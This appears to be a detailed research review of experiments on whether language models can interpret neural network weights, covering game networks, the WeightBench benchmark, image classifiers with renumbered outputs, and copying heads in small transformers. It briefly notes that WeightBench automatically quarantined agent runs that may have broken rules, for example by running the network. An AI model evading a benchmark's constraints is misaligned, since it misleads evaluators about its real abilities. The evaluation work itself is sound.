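Goworek and colleagues also gave the MIT networks to older models and to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A dash in the table means that the researchers gave no count.

| Model | Correct with real weights | Correct with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 games, 9 of 9 shapes | At chance |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 games, 8 of 9 shapes | At chance |
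| Claude Opus 5 | 28 of 29 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mostly guessed: "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 of 12 games, 4 of 9 shapes | – |
| Kimi K3 | 6 of 12 games | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 of 28, games and shapes together | 4 of 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 games | 17 of 116 |

DeepSeek and Qwen have almost the same success rate, 39% and 38%, but the shuffled runs suggest different explanations. DeepSeek still scored 29% when shuffling left no usable pattern in the weights. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%, so it was probably guessing most of the time. Qwen's success rate fell to 15% on shuffled weights. With more than a hundred runs in each condition, that drop is too large to attribute to chance, so Qwen must be getting some information from the weights, though not reliably.

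Qwen's results also vary by game. In 33 runs on each network, it correctly identified Breakout 15 times and Pac-Man 14 times, in each case about twice as often as it gave its most common wrong answer. It identified Freeway 12 times but gave one wrong answer 11 times, and it identified Pong nine times but gave a single wrong answer ten times.

This larger sample changes how to take the runs that Willison did on his laptop. He tried Qwen once on each game. It correctly named Pac-Man with 72% confidence, Pong with 75% and Breakout with 88%, each after 46 to 65 minutes, and it was still working on Freeway when he published. At the rates that Goworek and colleagues measured, the chance of getting all three right is

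15/33 × 14/33 × 9/33 ≈ 0.05

or about one in 19. His software and settings may have differed from theirs, but he was probably lucky. He reported exactly what happened, and a reader on 3 November would still have come away with much too high an opinion of Qwen. At that point the evidence for Astra's game reading looked similar, with one correct answer for each of four networks. Repetition confirmed Astra's result and cut Qwen's to 38%. Willison also ran Kimi K3.1 Pro once, on Breakout, and it was right. There the larger sample agrees with him, since Kimi named Breakout in all three of the Turing runs.

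On the new games, Qwen found the three-by-three grid of holes in 3 of 10 runs and the shooter's fixed row in 2 of 10, but it never accurately described a whole game.

### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets 42 tasks with fixed scoring, which makes models easier to compare than a collection of separate trials does. In the ten that test reading, agents have to identify what a small network was trained on, find copying heads in a transformer whose input and output layers have been removed, or work out what extra training taught a model by comparing its weights before and after. They can analyse the weights in Python but cannot run forward passes, so this is code-assisted reading.

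The score for every task in the benchmark is

score = *S* × e^(−2.23*D*) × (1 − 0.1*u*) × (1 − 0.1*c*)

*S* measures success at the task, *D* is the damage to a network's other abilities, *u* is the size of the edit, and *c* is the share of the compute budget the agent used. A reading task involves no edit, so *D* and *u* are zero and *S* is accuracy. An agent that reads perfectly scores 1 if it uses none of its compute budget and 0.9 if it uses all of it.

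| Model | Mean score on the ten reading tasks | Quarantined runs, all 42 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 | 7 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 11 of 77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 7 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 1 of 77 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 | 13 of 42 |

An automatic audit quarantines any run in which the agent may have broken the rules, for example by running the network (last column). A quarantined run scores zero until a person reviews it. Nobody has reviewed any of them, so Marasini and colleagues call their scores lower bounds. GPT-6.1-sol did each of the ten reading tasks once and averaged above 0.9. A single zero would have made that impossible, so none of those runs can have been quarantined. Opus generally did each task twice. If four of its 11 quarantined runs were reading runs that deserved full marks, counting them would close the gap with GPT-6.1-sol.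 Haiku's narrow lead over the larger Sonnet is even less secure.

Marasini and colleagues didn't test Astra, and they used one random seed for all the networks. The average score of 0.744 also combines quite different skills, so it could reflect moderate success on every task or perfect scores on some and failure on others. The results support their conclusion that strong models can already read small networks when they have Python, but don't help determine how much Astra understands from printed numbers alone.

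### Where the skill came from

Models' reading of weights improved sharply within a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, mostly guessed. Opus 5, released in July 2026, was right 28 times out of 29. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) likewise found quick gains across releases on a benchmark of repairing networks. Goworek and colleagues point out that outside researchers were the first to report these abilities, which suggests that the companies hadn't set out to produce them.

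They suspect that the improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Their main candidate is reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which rewards a model for staying with a long task, dividing it into parts and putting the results together. Reading weights unaided needs similar persistence. They also suggest that newer models may know more about mechanistic interpretability. That would fit their theory less well, because a model can also learn from newer papers during its initial training.

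Goworek and colleagues' evidence that the underlying models stayed the same comes from tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. A company often introduces a new tokeniser with a new base model and usually keeps the old one when it trains an existing model further. They sent the same twelve short texts to several models and compared the token counts. The counts were identical for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and those for Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also matched one another.

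This is a clever test for outsiders, but weak evidence. Twelve short texts might not reveal a small change in the vocabulary, and a company can train an entirely new model with an old tokeniser, as Goworek and colleagues acknowledge. The Claude comparison also starts too late to cover the improvement in reading, because Opus 4.5 was the model that mostly guessed and the matching counts go back only to Opus 4.8.

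There are other reasons to doubt that Astra is an older model with more training. OpenAI credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI built Astra with a new architecture, which would normally require a new base model. Neither point weakens the theory much as it applies to reading, though. Goworek and colleagues found that the July models, two months before Astra, already read weights well, and that the ability to write strong networks arrived with Astra.

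Open-weight models would allow a more direct test. Kimi K3 named 6 of 12 games and K3.1 Pro named 11. If their developer also published the weights from before fine-tuning, anyone could compare them to see whether the two releases started from the same base model.

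## Image classifiers and the role of familiar datasets

All four games in the MIT experiment were famous, so Astra could have matched a rough pattern to a title it already knew. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed of BRAC University in Dhaka looked for that kind of shortcut using networks that classify pictures. He tested Claude Opus 5.5, not Astra, and ran most of his conditions only once. Claude calculated accurately from the weights, but when asked what the pictures showed, it usually named a well-known dataset, whether or not it was the right one.

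### Networks without a map

Ahmed trained convolutional networks with about 125,000 weights each. Each network has three convolutions with batch normalisation, then a layer of hidden units and one output per class. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's values towards a standard average and spread, using running averages collected during training.

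Nobody can turn these weights into the kind of heatmap that identified the games. There, the prompt labelled the input channels and each first-layer weight belonged to one cell of the board. A filter applies the same weights to every part of a picture, so a reader may learn from it that the network responds to green or to vertical edges, but not where they appear. The layers next to the image and the classes are also tiny. In one of the networks, the weights divide up like this:

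| Part of the network | Weights |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 448 |
| Second convolution | 4,640 |
| Third convolution | 18,496 |
| Batch normalisation | 224 |
| Hidden layer | 102,500 |
| Output layer | 1,010 |
| Total | 127,318 |

The first convolution and the output layer together have 1,458 weights, about 1% of the network. In the game networks, the input layer alone had 93% of the weights.

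Ahmed used five image datasets, all at 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. KMNIST has handwritten Japanese characters, and SAT-6 has satellite images of six kinds of land cover. Of the other two datasets, one has cats and dogs and the other has ten kinds of fast food. The prompt gave the formula for each layer and every number to three decimal places. It labelled the input channels red, green and blue, but did not name the dataset or classes or describe the training settings. Claude had no tools and had to answer in a single reply.

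Ahmed rebuilt each network from the text of its prompt to check that the printouts were complete. Rounding changed the accuracy by at most a third of a percentage point. He then used scripts to compare the values Claude quoted with the real ones. In the twelve sessions he tallied, 162 of 164 quoted items matched, so Claude's errors seldom came from misreading a number.

### What Claude calculated

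Ahmed stopped some of the SAT-6 networks after only three training steps, and Claude inferred that they had taken about three. The clue was in the running averages. PyTorch, the software library he used, starts the running variance of every channel at 1 and updates it at each step:

new running variance = 0.9 × old running variance + 0.1 × variance in the current batch

If a channel's values hardly vary, the second term is close to zero and the running variance shrinks by a tenth at each step. It starts at 1 and falls to 0.81 after two steps, 0.9³ = 0.729 after three and 0.656 after four, so values near 0.729 point to three steps. The scale factors in batch normalisation also start at 1 and had barely changed.

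This inference depends on knowing that PyTorch multiplies by 0.9 by default. If the factor were 0.95, six steps would leave 0.735 of the starting value. That is close to the 0.729 left by three steps at 0.9, so a reader who assumed the default would still answer three.

Claude made a similar deduction about KMNIST, whose characters are grey. The prompt described the input as a colour image, and Claude rejected that on both networks it saw. When a picture is grey, its red, green and blue channels are identical, so training changes the corresponding weights of a filter by identical amounts. Any difference between them must date from the random starting values. PyTorch draws those between −1/√27 and 1/√27, because each first-layer filter has 27 weights, so two of them can differ by at most

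2/√27 ≈ 0.385

The largest differences in the two networks were 0.367 and 0.345, and Claude concluded that the pictures were grey. This was correct, but the differences didn't prove it. A difference above 0.385 would have ruled out grey pictures, but colour pictures can also produce smaller differences. Two of the fast-food networks were trained on colour photographs, and their largest differences are just under 0.385.

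Ahmed's argument depends most on a calculation from the output layer's weights. Each hidden unit has one weight for every class, and a positive weight raises that class's score while a negative one lowers it. In both of the first two CIFAR-10 networks, the most common pattern of signs separates outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. Seven hidden units have this pattern, and no other pattern occurs in more than three. In CIFAR-10's standard class order, those four outputs are airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the other six are animals.

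Claude found this split and named CIFAR-10 with 90% and 92% confidence. The inference was reasonable because there are 210 ways to pick four outputs out of ten, and a network trained on other pictures would be unlikely to single out these four.

### Moving the vehicles

CIFAR-10's ten classes have a standard order, so anyone who recognises the dataset can label a network's outputs from memory, without looking at another weight. When GPT-6 Astra says that output 4 is "deer", it may have found deer-like features in the network, or it may simply remember that deer is number 4. Both methods give the same answer if the network uses the standard order.

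Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that tracing features through the network and relying on the remembered order of the classes would lead to different answers. The vehicles became outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the network recognises pictures exactly as well as before. A reader who traces the features of an automobile should still identify output 4 as the automobile, while one who relies on the remembered order should call it a deer.

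| Output | Actual class after renumbering | Class in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Claude found the new group of outputs, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it was still calculating from the weights. But it then named the outputs according to the standard CIFAR-10 order, mistaking automobile and truck for deer and horse and describing the ship as a four-legged animal too. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got every one wrong. It nevertheless concluded that the groups fitted the standard order, and identified the dataset as CIFAR-10 with 72% confidence.

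Claude could have noticed that the standard class order led to a contradiction. Under that order, the group it had found would be bird, deer, dog and horse, which sounds plausible, but the other group would put cat and frog with airplane, automobile, ship and truck. Claude also remarked that "cat" and "dog" seemed to have opposite weights. Output 5, which Claude took to be dog, was actually ship. The opposite weights were a good clue that the outputs had been renumbered, but Claude listed them as evidence against CIFAR-10 and never considered that the outputs might be in a different order.

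The result also changes how to interpret Claude's best scores. Claude correctly named all ten classes on two CIFAR-10 networks in the standard order, including one with deliberately odd layer sizes. But it wrote about the other network that "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." It said it had relied on the usual order to tell cat from dog or automobile from truck, so by its own account much of that perfect score came from recall.

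The renumbering test is a better control than reordering the hidden units, and Kundu himself recommended changing what the inputs or outputs mean instead. But Ahmed ran the test only once, on one network, using the first version of his question, which asked for the name of any well-known dataset that the training data resembled. He later switched to a version that asks for a description and makes the name optional, but didn't repeat the test with it.

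### Scrambled weights

Ahmed also scrambled the values within each array of a CIFAR-10 network, which reduced its accuracy from 82% to 8%. Claude still answered "CIFAR-10", with 45% confidence. It correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, and said that its guess rested partly on how common the dataset is. But it also said that the weights suited natural colour photographs, which can't be determined from scrambled weights.

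This answer passed under Ahmed's scoring rule because Claude's confidence was below 50%. That seems generous, since Claude had named a dataset from scrambled weights. But the prompt described the network as trained on images and gave no hint that anything might be wrong with it. Claude had more help with Kundu's untrained networks, because the prompts included "untrained" as a possible answer and the networks' starting values were recognizable. A scrambled network still has its trained values, only in different positions.

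### Frogs in the forest

On the less familiar datasets, Claude's answers were mostly wrong in the same direction. MNIST, which is in the table, is the best-known collection of handwritten digits. CIFAKE is a collection of real and AI-generated pictures.

| Training pictures | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food (three networks) | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 every time | 45–60% |
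| KMNIST (two networks) | 98% | MNIST both times | 80–85% |
| Cats vs Dogs (two networks) | 88% | CIFAKE once, Cats vs Dogs once | 30–35% |
| SAT-6 (one network) | 99.6% | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

The fast-food result is the least surprising. Those networks had learned from only 2,400 pictures and were wrong almost half the time, so their weights may have contained little about food. Claude never mentioned food, but it noticed that the networks had trained only lightly. In one session it wrote that it chose CIFAR-10 because the dataset is common, not because of the weights.

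Ahmed was partly responsible for the KMNIST error. Claude estimated the value of the dark background at about −0.41 and compared it with the standard values, −0.42 for MNIST and −0.55 for KMNIST. But Ahmed had added a black border to the characters before standardising them, which moved the true value to −0.47, closer to MNIST's. So Claude had a reason to choose MNIST besides its fame. Claude also recognised grey strokes on a dark background, which fits both datasets.

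SAT-6 is the most telling case because the network was nearly perfect and Claude had some of the right evidence. Claude found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" when the correct label was "trees". When Ahmed ran satellite images through the network, the feature did respond to green, and most strongly to trees.

Claude also found, correctly, that outputs 1 and 3 are closely related, but it called them cat and dog when the classes are building and road. It called output 0 "bird" because a feature it took for blue favours that output. Here the calculation was wrong as well as the label, since the feature responds less to bluer pictures.

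CIFAR-10's six animal classes, in their usual order, are bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. Numbering them from zero puts bird, cat, dog and frog at 0, 1, 3 and 4, the same outputs Claude gave them. Claude seems to have taken the animals from its remembered list and numbered them this way. It made the same mistake in the renumbering test, but this network was not trained on any images of animals.

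Claude also read a SAT-6 network whose training had stopped after three steps and which was right only 36% of the time. Claude gave a generic list of outdoor scenes, with 3% confidence in the classes. Four of the six names matched real classes, though none was assigned to the right output. For the nearly perfect network, none of Claude's six names matched. Counting correct class names would therefore rank a guess above an answer that contained real findings about the weights.

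The networks trained on CIFAR-10, KMNIST and fast food images all had 32×32 inputs and ten outputs, and the prompts were identical apart from the weights. GPT-6 Astra still distinguished KMNIST's grey characters from the colour photographs, so input size and output count can't fully explain its answers. It used the weights to narrow the choice, then picked a famous dataset from the remaining options.

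### How far the conclusion reaches

Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with prior knowledge of datasets. He found no evidence that it traces signals from the image through to the classes. Kundu's repeated runs on the same model support the part about prior knowledge. Kundu's control networks turned out to have the same dimensions as LunarLander, so he padded them to ten inputs and five actions. Those happen to be the dimensions of one role in simple_adversary, a multi-agent benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 runs.

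In the other seven runs, Claude noticed that some inputs were unused, and it named the right task every time. In one, it reasoned that the weights on an unused input never change during training, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and correctly answered Acrobot, a task about swinging a two-jointed arm. So Claude doesn't always settle on a familiar answer. But it could also explain away good evidence, as it did with the "cat" and "dog" that had opposite weights. In Kundu's first padded version of CartPole, a task with only two actions, the four outputs came in nearly identical pairs. Claude saw this every time but mistook the pairs for LunarLander's side engines.

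The claim about tracing is harder to judge. Claude wrote in several sessions that it had skipped most of the middle layers. In one session, it looked at 10 of 78 hidden units and reported that the evidence for one class was strongest at the top of the picture, which it took for heads and ears. Across all 78 units, the evidence is strongest in the second of four rows. But Ahmed checked four of its claims about which output a feature in the satellite network favours, and three were right, so it had at least some success at connecting one part of a network to another.

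Running one picture through the 127,318-weight network takes about 2.9 million multiplications, and Claude could write at most 128,000 tokens, so no reader could have done much more by hand. Ahmed acknowledges that tracing so many weights in one reply may be impossible for anyone. His results are good evidence that Claude didn't trace these networks fully, but they can't show whether it would understand a smaller one.

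Ahmed's results also call for caution because he used one model and one family of networks, trained from a single random seed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, assigned the scores under rules he had mostly written in advance, and no second person checked the scores. This hardly matters for the renumbering test, where answers such as "ship" and "dog" are easy to tell apart, but it matters more for answers marked "partial". The sessions on the scrambled network and the accurate SAT-6 network both reached the output limit and continued after an automatic message. Readers also have to ask Ahmed for the transcripts, whereas Takehi and colleagues published theirs.

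### Testing Astra

None of this shows how Astra would do on the same networks. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra gave some new games familiar names that didn't fit, so it may share this tendency, though its descriptions of the games were often better than the names. Nobody has reported giving it a classifier with renumbered outputs.

That test is the one most worth repeating, with several different orders, several runs of each and the later version of the question. Telling Astra that the outputs may be in any order would also help, so that it doesn't have to guess that they were shuffled. Astra would have to tell the four vehicles apart, because it could identify them as a group without tracing anything, by recognising CIFAR-10 from a split of four and six and remembering that the dataset has four vehicles. Guessing their order would succeed one time in 24, so two or three successes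 on different orders would be strong evidence that Astra was reading the weights.

The next test should use the accurate SAT-6 network, because a failure to read it would be hard to blame on the network having learned nothing. Ahmed also proposes varying the image size and training settings to test whether a model can still work out the number of steps when PyTorch's defaults don't apply.

He thinks the most direct test is a forward pass, in which the model gets one input and must give the exact outputs. His current networks require 2.9 million multiplications per picture, so failure on them would be uninformative and the test needs much smaller networks. He also suggests allowing Python while keeping everything else the same. If a model could then recognise the satellite images, the obstacle would have been the amount of arithmetic rather than an inability to interpret weights.

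## Finding copying heads and the training language in small transformers

In the third MIT experiment, Takehi and colleagues let Astra do the arithmetic in Python. The networks were three small transformers that predict the next character of a text. One was trained on Python code, one on English and one on romaji, which is Japanese written in Latin letters. The researchers removed the embedding, which turns each character into a vector, and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for every possible next character. Astra was given the four blocks in between but could not run them. It had to name the training language and list the copying heads.

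Astra made two attempts on each of the three models and named the right training language all six times. Its lists of copying heads matched the measured ones exactly in all three models. Maier considers these lists the strongest part of the experiment because the researchers could check them against measurements of the running models.

### Naming the language

Without the embedding, a reader can't tell from the weights which pattern stands for "e" and which for a bracket, but can still estimate how many characters the network tells apart. That estimate can help identify the training language, because Python code uses most of the keyboard, while romaji needs little more than twenty letters and some punctuation.

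Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, and his results indicate how useful this clue is. He trained models on Python's standard library, English Wikipedia and romanised Japanese literature, using about 30 megabytes of each. Claude estimated that the Python model used 75 to 100 directions for its characters and that the other two used 26 to 38. The Python model's higher count should have pointed to code, but Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, with 30–40% confidence. It argued that the Python model's count was "too gradual for source code", and it never considered romanised Japanese.

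Astra got six out of six right and Claude got five out of 15, but the questions seem to have differed. Maier describes Astra as choosing among three candidates, whereas Kundu gave Claude no list. A reader who knows the answer is Python, romaji or English and finds an unusually large set of characters will pick Python. With an open question, it is easier to find another explanation for the same number of characters. The list may therefore account for much of the gap between the scores.

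Unless Astra was lucky, it must have used more than the character count, because Claude's estimates for English and romaji were in the same range. Romaji alternates consonants and vowels much more strictly than English does, which might be detectable in the middle blocks.

By the same argument as for the games, a reader who ignored the weights would name all six correctly at most once in 729 tries:

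(⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓)² = 1/729

This treats the two attempts on each model as independent evidence, which may be too generous. If Astra measured a real difference between the models but only guessed which language it indicated, the second attempt would probably repeat the guess. Three random guesses would all be right one time in 27.

Astra's stated confidence was between 48% and 62%. If that confidence was accurate, we would expect it to get three or four of the six right. A perfect score would happen about one time in 36 if the answers were independent (0.55⁶ ≈ 0.03), or one time in six if the two attempts on each model always succeed or fail together. Six answers about three models are too few to tell whether Astra was underconfident or moderately lucky.

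### What an attention head computes

The method for finding copying heads comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This Anthropic paper rewrote the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret.

In Kundu's models, the vector for each position in the text has 384 numbers, and each of the four blocks has six heads. A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, Q, K and V, reduce a vector from 384 numbers to 64, and the fourth, O, expands 64 numbers back to 384. Write xᵢ for the vector at the current position *i*. Leaving out biases, the head gives each position *j* up to that point a score:

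score(*i*, *j*) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

The head divides these scores by 8, the square root of 64, and converts them into shares of attention that add up to 1. A higher score means a larger share. If aᵢⱼ is the share that position *j* gets, the head adds this to the current vector:

output = sum over *j* of aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

The four matrices appear only in the two products introduced earlier, query–key (QᵀK) and output–value (OV). The individual matrices are much less informative than these products. Doubling every number in Q and halving every number in K would change both matrices but leave all the scores the same.

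### How two heads continue a pattern

In the earlier example of "Kowalski" and "Kowal", the current character is "l", and the useful information, the "s", is one place after the earlier "l". This is awkward for a single head, because the vector at the "s" starts out with no information about the character before it. Elhage and colleagues found that two heads in different layers can solve the problem together:

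1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends to the position just before its own. At the "s", it adds the information that the preceding character was "l".
2. In a later layer, the copying head at the current "l" gives high scores to positions that come after an "l". This leads it to the "s".
3. The copying head's OV product adds the pattern for "s" to the current vector, which makes "s" a more likely prediction.

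They called the later head an induction head, and found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

The connection between the two heads is visible in their weights. After the first step, the vector at position *j* includes O₁V₁xⱼ₋₁, where the subscript 1 marks the earlier head's matrices. The later head's score then includes this term:

xᵢᵀ (Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁) xⱼ₋₁

The matrix in brackets compares the current character with the one just before position *j*. If it gives high values when the two are the same, the later head will attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current character. This is called K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through K. Its strength is

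composition = ‖Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁‖ / (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ × ‖O₁V₁‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Even unrelated matrices give a value above zero, so the result means little without a comparison to random matrices of the same size.

### Scoring a head for copying

A head that attends to the right place might still do something other than copy, and its OV product can show whether it copies. For example, in a language with two characters, *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1), a head might have the OV product diag(0.9, 0.8), the matrix with 0.9 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This head raises *a* by 0.9 when it reads *a* and raises *b* by 0.8 when it reads *b*, so it copies both characters.

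Real matrices are never this tidy, so Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues. Some vectors keep their direction when a matrix multiplies them, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which such a vector grows or shrinks. If λ is positive, the head writes the same pattern that it read. If λ is negative, it writes the opposite. The copying score compares the eigenvalues with their sizes:

copying score = Σλ / Σ|λ|

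| OV product | Eigenvalues | Copying score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.7 / 1.7 = 1 | Each character raises itself |
| diag(0.9, −0.8) | 0.9 and −0.8 | 0.1 / 1.7 ≈ 0.06 | *a* raises itself, *b* lowers itself |
| diag(−0.9, −0.8) | −0.9 and −0.8 | −1.7 / 1.7 = −1 | Each character lowers itself |
| Rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 0 / 2 = 0 | *a* raises *b*, and *b* raises *a* |

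A head can get a perfect score without copying reliably. If its matrix has rows (1, 5) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1, which gives a perfect score, but when the head reads *b*, it raises *a* by 5 and *b* by only 1. A high score is a good reason to suspect copying, but it is still worth running the model to check.

### Working without the outer layers

With a complete model, the copying calculation multiplies the embedding, the OV product and the unembedding to show how reading each character changes the score of every character. Astra had neither the embedding nor the unembedding, so it had to work with the 384-number vectors, where a positive eigenvalue means only that the head writes back the pattern it read. This amounts to copying a character if the embedding and unembedding use similar patterns for that character, which is likely but not guaranteed.

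The missing layers affect K-composition less, because all four matrices in Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁ belong to the middle blocks. Four blocks of six heads give 216 pairs of an earlier and a later head, which Python can go through in moments.

Goworek and colleagues report that Astra found the heads by multiplying weight matrices. They quote the MIT team, which calls this "a method presented by Elhage et al., which we never mentioned to Astra". Kundu describes Claude's calculations in more detail, and they followed the same plan in all 15 runs. Claude formed the query–key and output–value products for each head, often including the scaling factors from the preceding normalisation step, and examined their spectra (a matrix's set of stretching factors, such as its eigenvalues). It then calculated composition scores, compared them with scores for random matrices, and tested the later heads for what it called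 "the shifted-context match of induction".

Previous-token heads were harder to find because the embedding that marks positions was missing too. Claude separated the directions that seemed to carry characters from those that seemed to carry positions, and treated the heads that work on positions as rotations. If position is a clock hand that turns by a fixed angle with each character, a head that attends one place back needs a matrix that turns the hand back by that angle. The matrix's eigenvalues give the angle it turns, but the angle per character was in the missing embedding. Two heads that turn the hand by 20 and 40 degrees may therefore attend one and two places back, or two and four. On the Python model, Claude had to guess which first-layer head attends one place back. It chose the same head in three of five runs and a different head in each of the other two.

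The ban on running the network also covered running it on random or invented vectors. Otherwise, Claude could have fed the blocks the same series of random vectors twice and seen which heads attended to the first copy, which might well have exposed the copying heads without any analysis of the weights. Kundu read the 24 pieces of code that his filter flagged as possible violations, and all of them calculated baselines from random matrices, which the rules allowed.

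### How to measure a copying head

To get a list of copying heads to compare with Claude's, Kundu ran the complete models on sequences of random characters, each repeated once. Random text has no spelling or grammar, so a model can predict the second copy only by finding the first. At each character in the second copy, he recorded how much attention each head gave to the position right after the same character in the first copy. If the text is "q7xbq7xb", a copying head at the second "7" should attend to the first "x". A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes to these positions, and he counted heads that scored at least 0.3 as copying heads.

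Kundu chose the cutoff of 0.3 himself. The MIT team also used a threshold, and by that measure its Python model had three copying heads. Each of Kundu's models had one. In the table, 3.1 means layer 3, head 1, counting both from zero.

| Training text | Measured copying head | Induction score | Claude's most common list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 | 0.52 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 (5 of 5 runs) |
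| Romaji | 3.2 | 0.36 | 3.2 (5 of 5 runs) |
| English | 3.3 | 0.57 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 (3 of 5 runs) |

The measured list of copying heads depends on the kind of random text used in the test. When all characters were equally common, no head in the romaji or English model scored 0.3 or higher, so the test would have found no copying heads in two of the three models. Before asking Claude anything, Kundu therefore switched to drawing characters as often as they occur in the training text. Rare characters probably caused the low scores, since the English model has a vocabulary of 291 characters and must have seen many of them only a few times.

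Claude listed the measured head in all 15 runs. On Python and English, it usually also listed other heads from the same layer, with induction scores between 0.03 and 0.19. But in every run, every head it listed had a higher measured score than any it left out. So each list would be exactly right under some cutoff, though for some lists the cutoff would have to be unreasonably low, since a head with a score of 0.03 gives 97% of its attention to other positions.

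To match the measured lists exactly, Astra had to rank the heads correctly and stop in the right place. Stopping should be easy when a wide gap separates the last copying head from the next one, as in the Python and English models. Claude still listed too many heads in at least eight of those ten runs, so Astra probably did better on this point, although it and Claude analysed different networks.

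Kundu's induction score measures where a head attends but not what it writes. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper about a tool for examining attention heads, mentions an earlier finding of a head that performs "anti-induction", which makes a repetition less likely. Such a head could get a high induction score even though its copying score would be negative. In that case, analyzing the weights could correct the measurement.

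### What the exact match shows

Astra could hardly have guessed the copying heads. For the Python model alone, a blind guess at three heads out of 24 would have a 1 in 2,024 chance of being right. Someone who knows the literature can narrow this down, because a copying head needs a partner in an earlier layer. But even a guesser who knew which layer contained all of a model's copying heads, and how many there were, would have only a 1 in 20 chance of listing them correctly for the Python model. The chance would be at most 1 in 6 for each of the other two models, and at most 1 in 720 for all three, assuming that not all six heads in the layer were copying heads.

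So Astra used the weights correctly, applying a method published almost five years earlier. Takehi and colleagues didn't mention the method, but a question about copying heads leads to it naturally. Kundu's prompt gave a stronger hint by naming and explaining "induction" and "previous-token" heads. Claude used the term "K-composition" in every run, although the prompt didn't contain it, so it was clearly recalling the literature.

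Maier thinks this fits poorly with the MIT post's suggestion that the models read weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". He is right about this experiment, since Astra succeeded by writing a conventional algorithm that humans had designed. A useful comparison would be a fixed script that calculates the copying and composition scores for every head, with cutoffs chosen on other models. If the script produced the same lists, Astra's contribution would be to choose the method and adapt it to work without the embedding and unembedding, which the standard copying calculation needs. That takes real skill, but not the same skill as finding out how an unfamiliar component works.

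Relying on a known method can also make a reader miss things. In Kundu's Python model, the strongest previous-token head is 2.0, with a score of 0.66. Claude missed it in all five runs because it had concluded that previous-token heads must be in layer 0. That is true of any head that supplies a copying head in a two-layer model, but in a model with four blocks, the earlier head can be in any of the first three. On romaji and English, where the previous-token heads are in layer 0, Claude identified them correctly in nine of ten runs. Its error on Python resembles its mistaking satellite images for CIFAR-10, because both times it chose the most familiar possibility.

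### Larger models and unfamiliar heads

The copying heads are a small part of these networks. In Kundu's models, a single head has about 1.4% of the weights in the middle blocks. The MLPs have two-thirds of those weights, and neither experiment checked any claim about what the MLPs do. Elhage and colleagues developed their method on models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

Larger models are also harder to read because of interference, a term Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A model often represents more things than its vectors have numbers, so the directions for different things have to overlap. Multiplying matrices can then show a strong connection between parts that never work together on real text, and a reader may infer a role that doesn't exist. Character models require less overlap, since Kundu's have 81 to 291 characters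 and 384 numbers in each vector, while Qwen3.5-0.8B has 248,320 tokens and only 1,024 numbers in each vector.

The number of false alarms also grows quickly with model size. Suppose that one in a thousand unrelated pairs of heads looks connected. A small transformer with 216 pairs would probably have no false alarms. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers of 96 heads, which makes about 42 million pairs of an earlier and a later head. About 42,000 of those pairs would look connected by accident.

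Running the model can help remove these false alarms. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude Haiku 3.5, many connections that looked meaningful went unused across millions of tokens. In their own one-layer transformer, they scored each connection by how much it changed the model's outputs and whether the change helped. Code-assisted reading excludes this evidence, so a reader with only a large model's weights would struggle to tell real connections from accidental ones.

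A head that copies may also do other things. Luger and colleagues write that a head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They cite a head that researchers had identified as continuing ordered sequences, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday. On more varied text, it also copied words, made comparisons and produced acronyms. Copying also becomes less literal in large models, where a head may match a word with its translation instead of an exact repetition. The measured list comes from a very narrow task, repeated random characters, so it shows which heads copy in that test but not what else they do in ordinary Python code.

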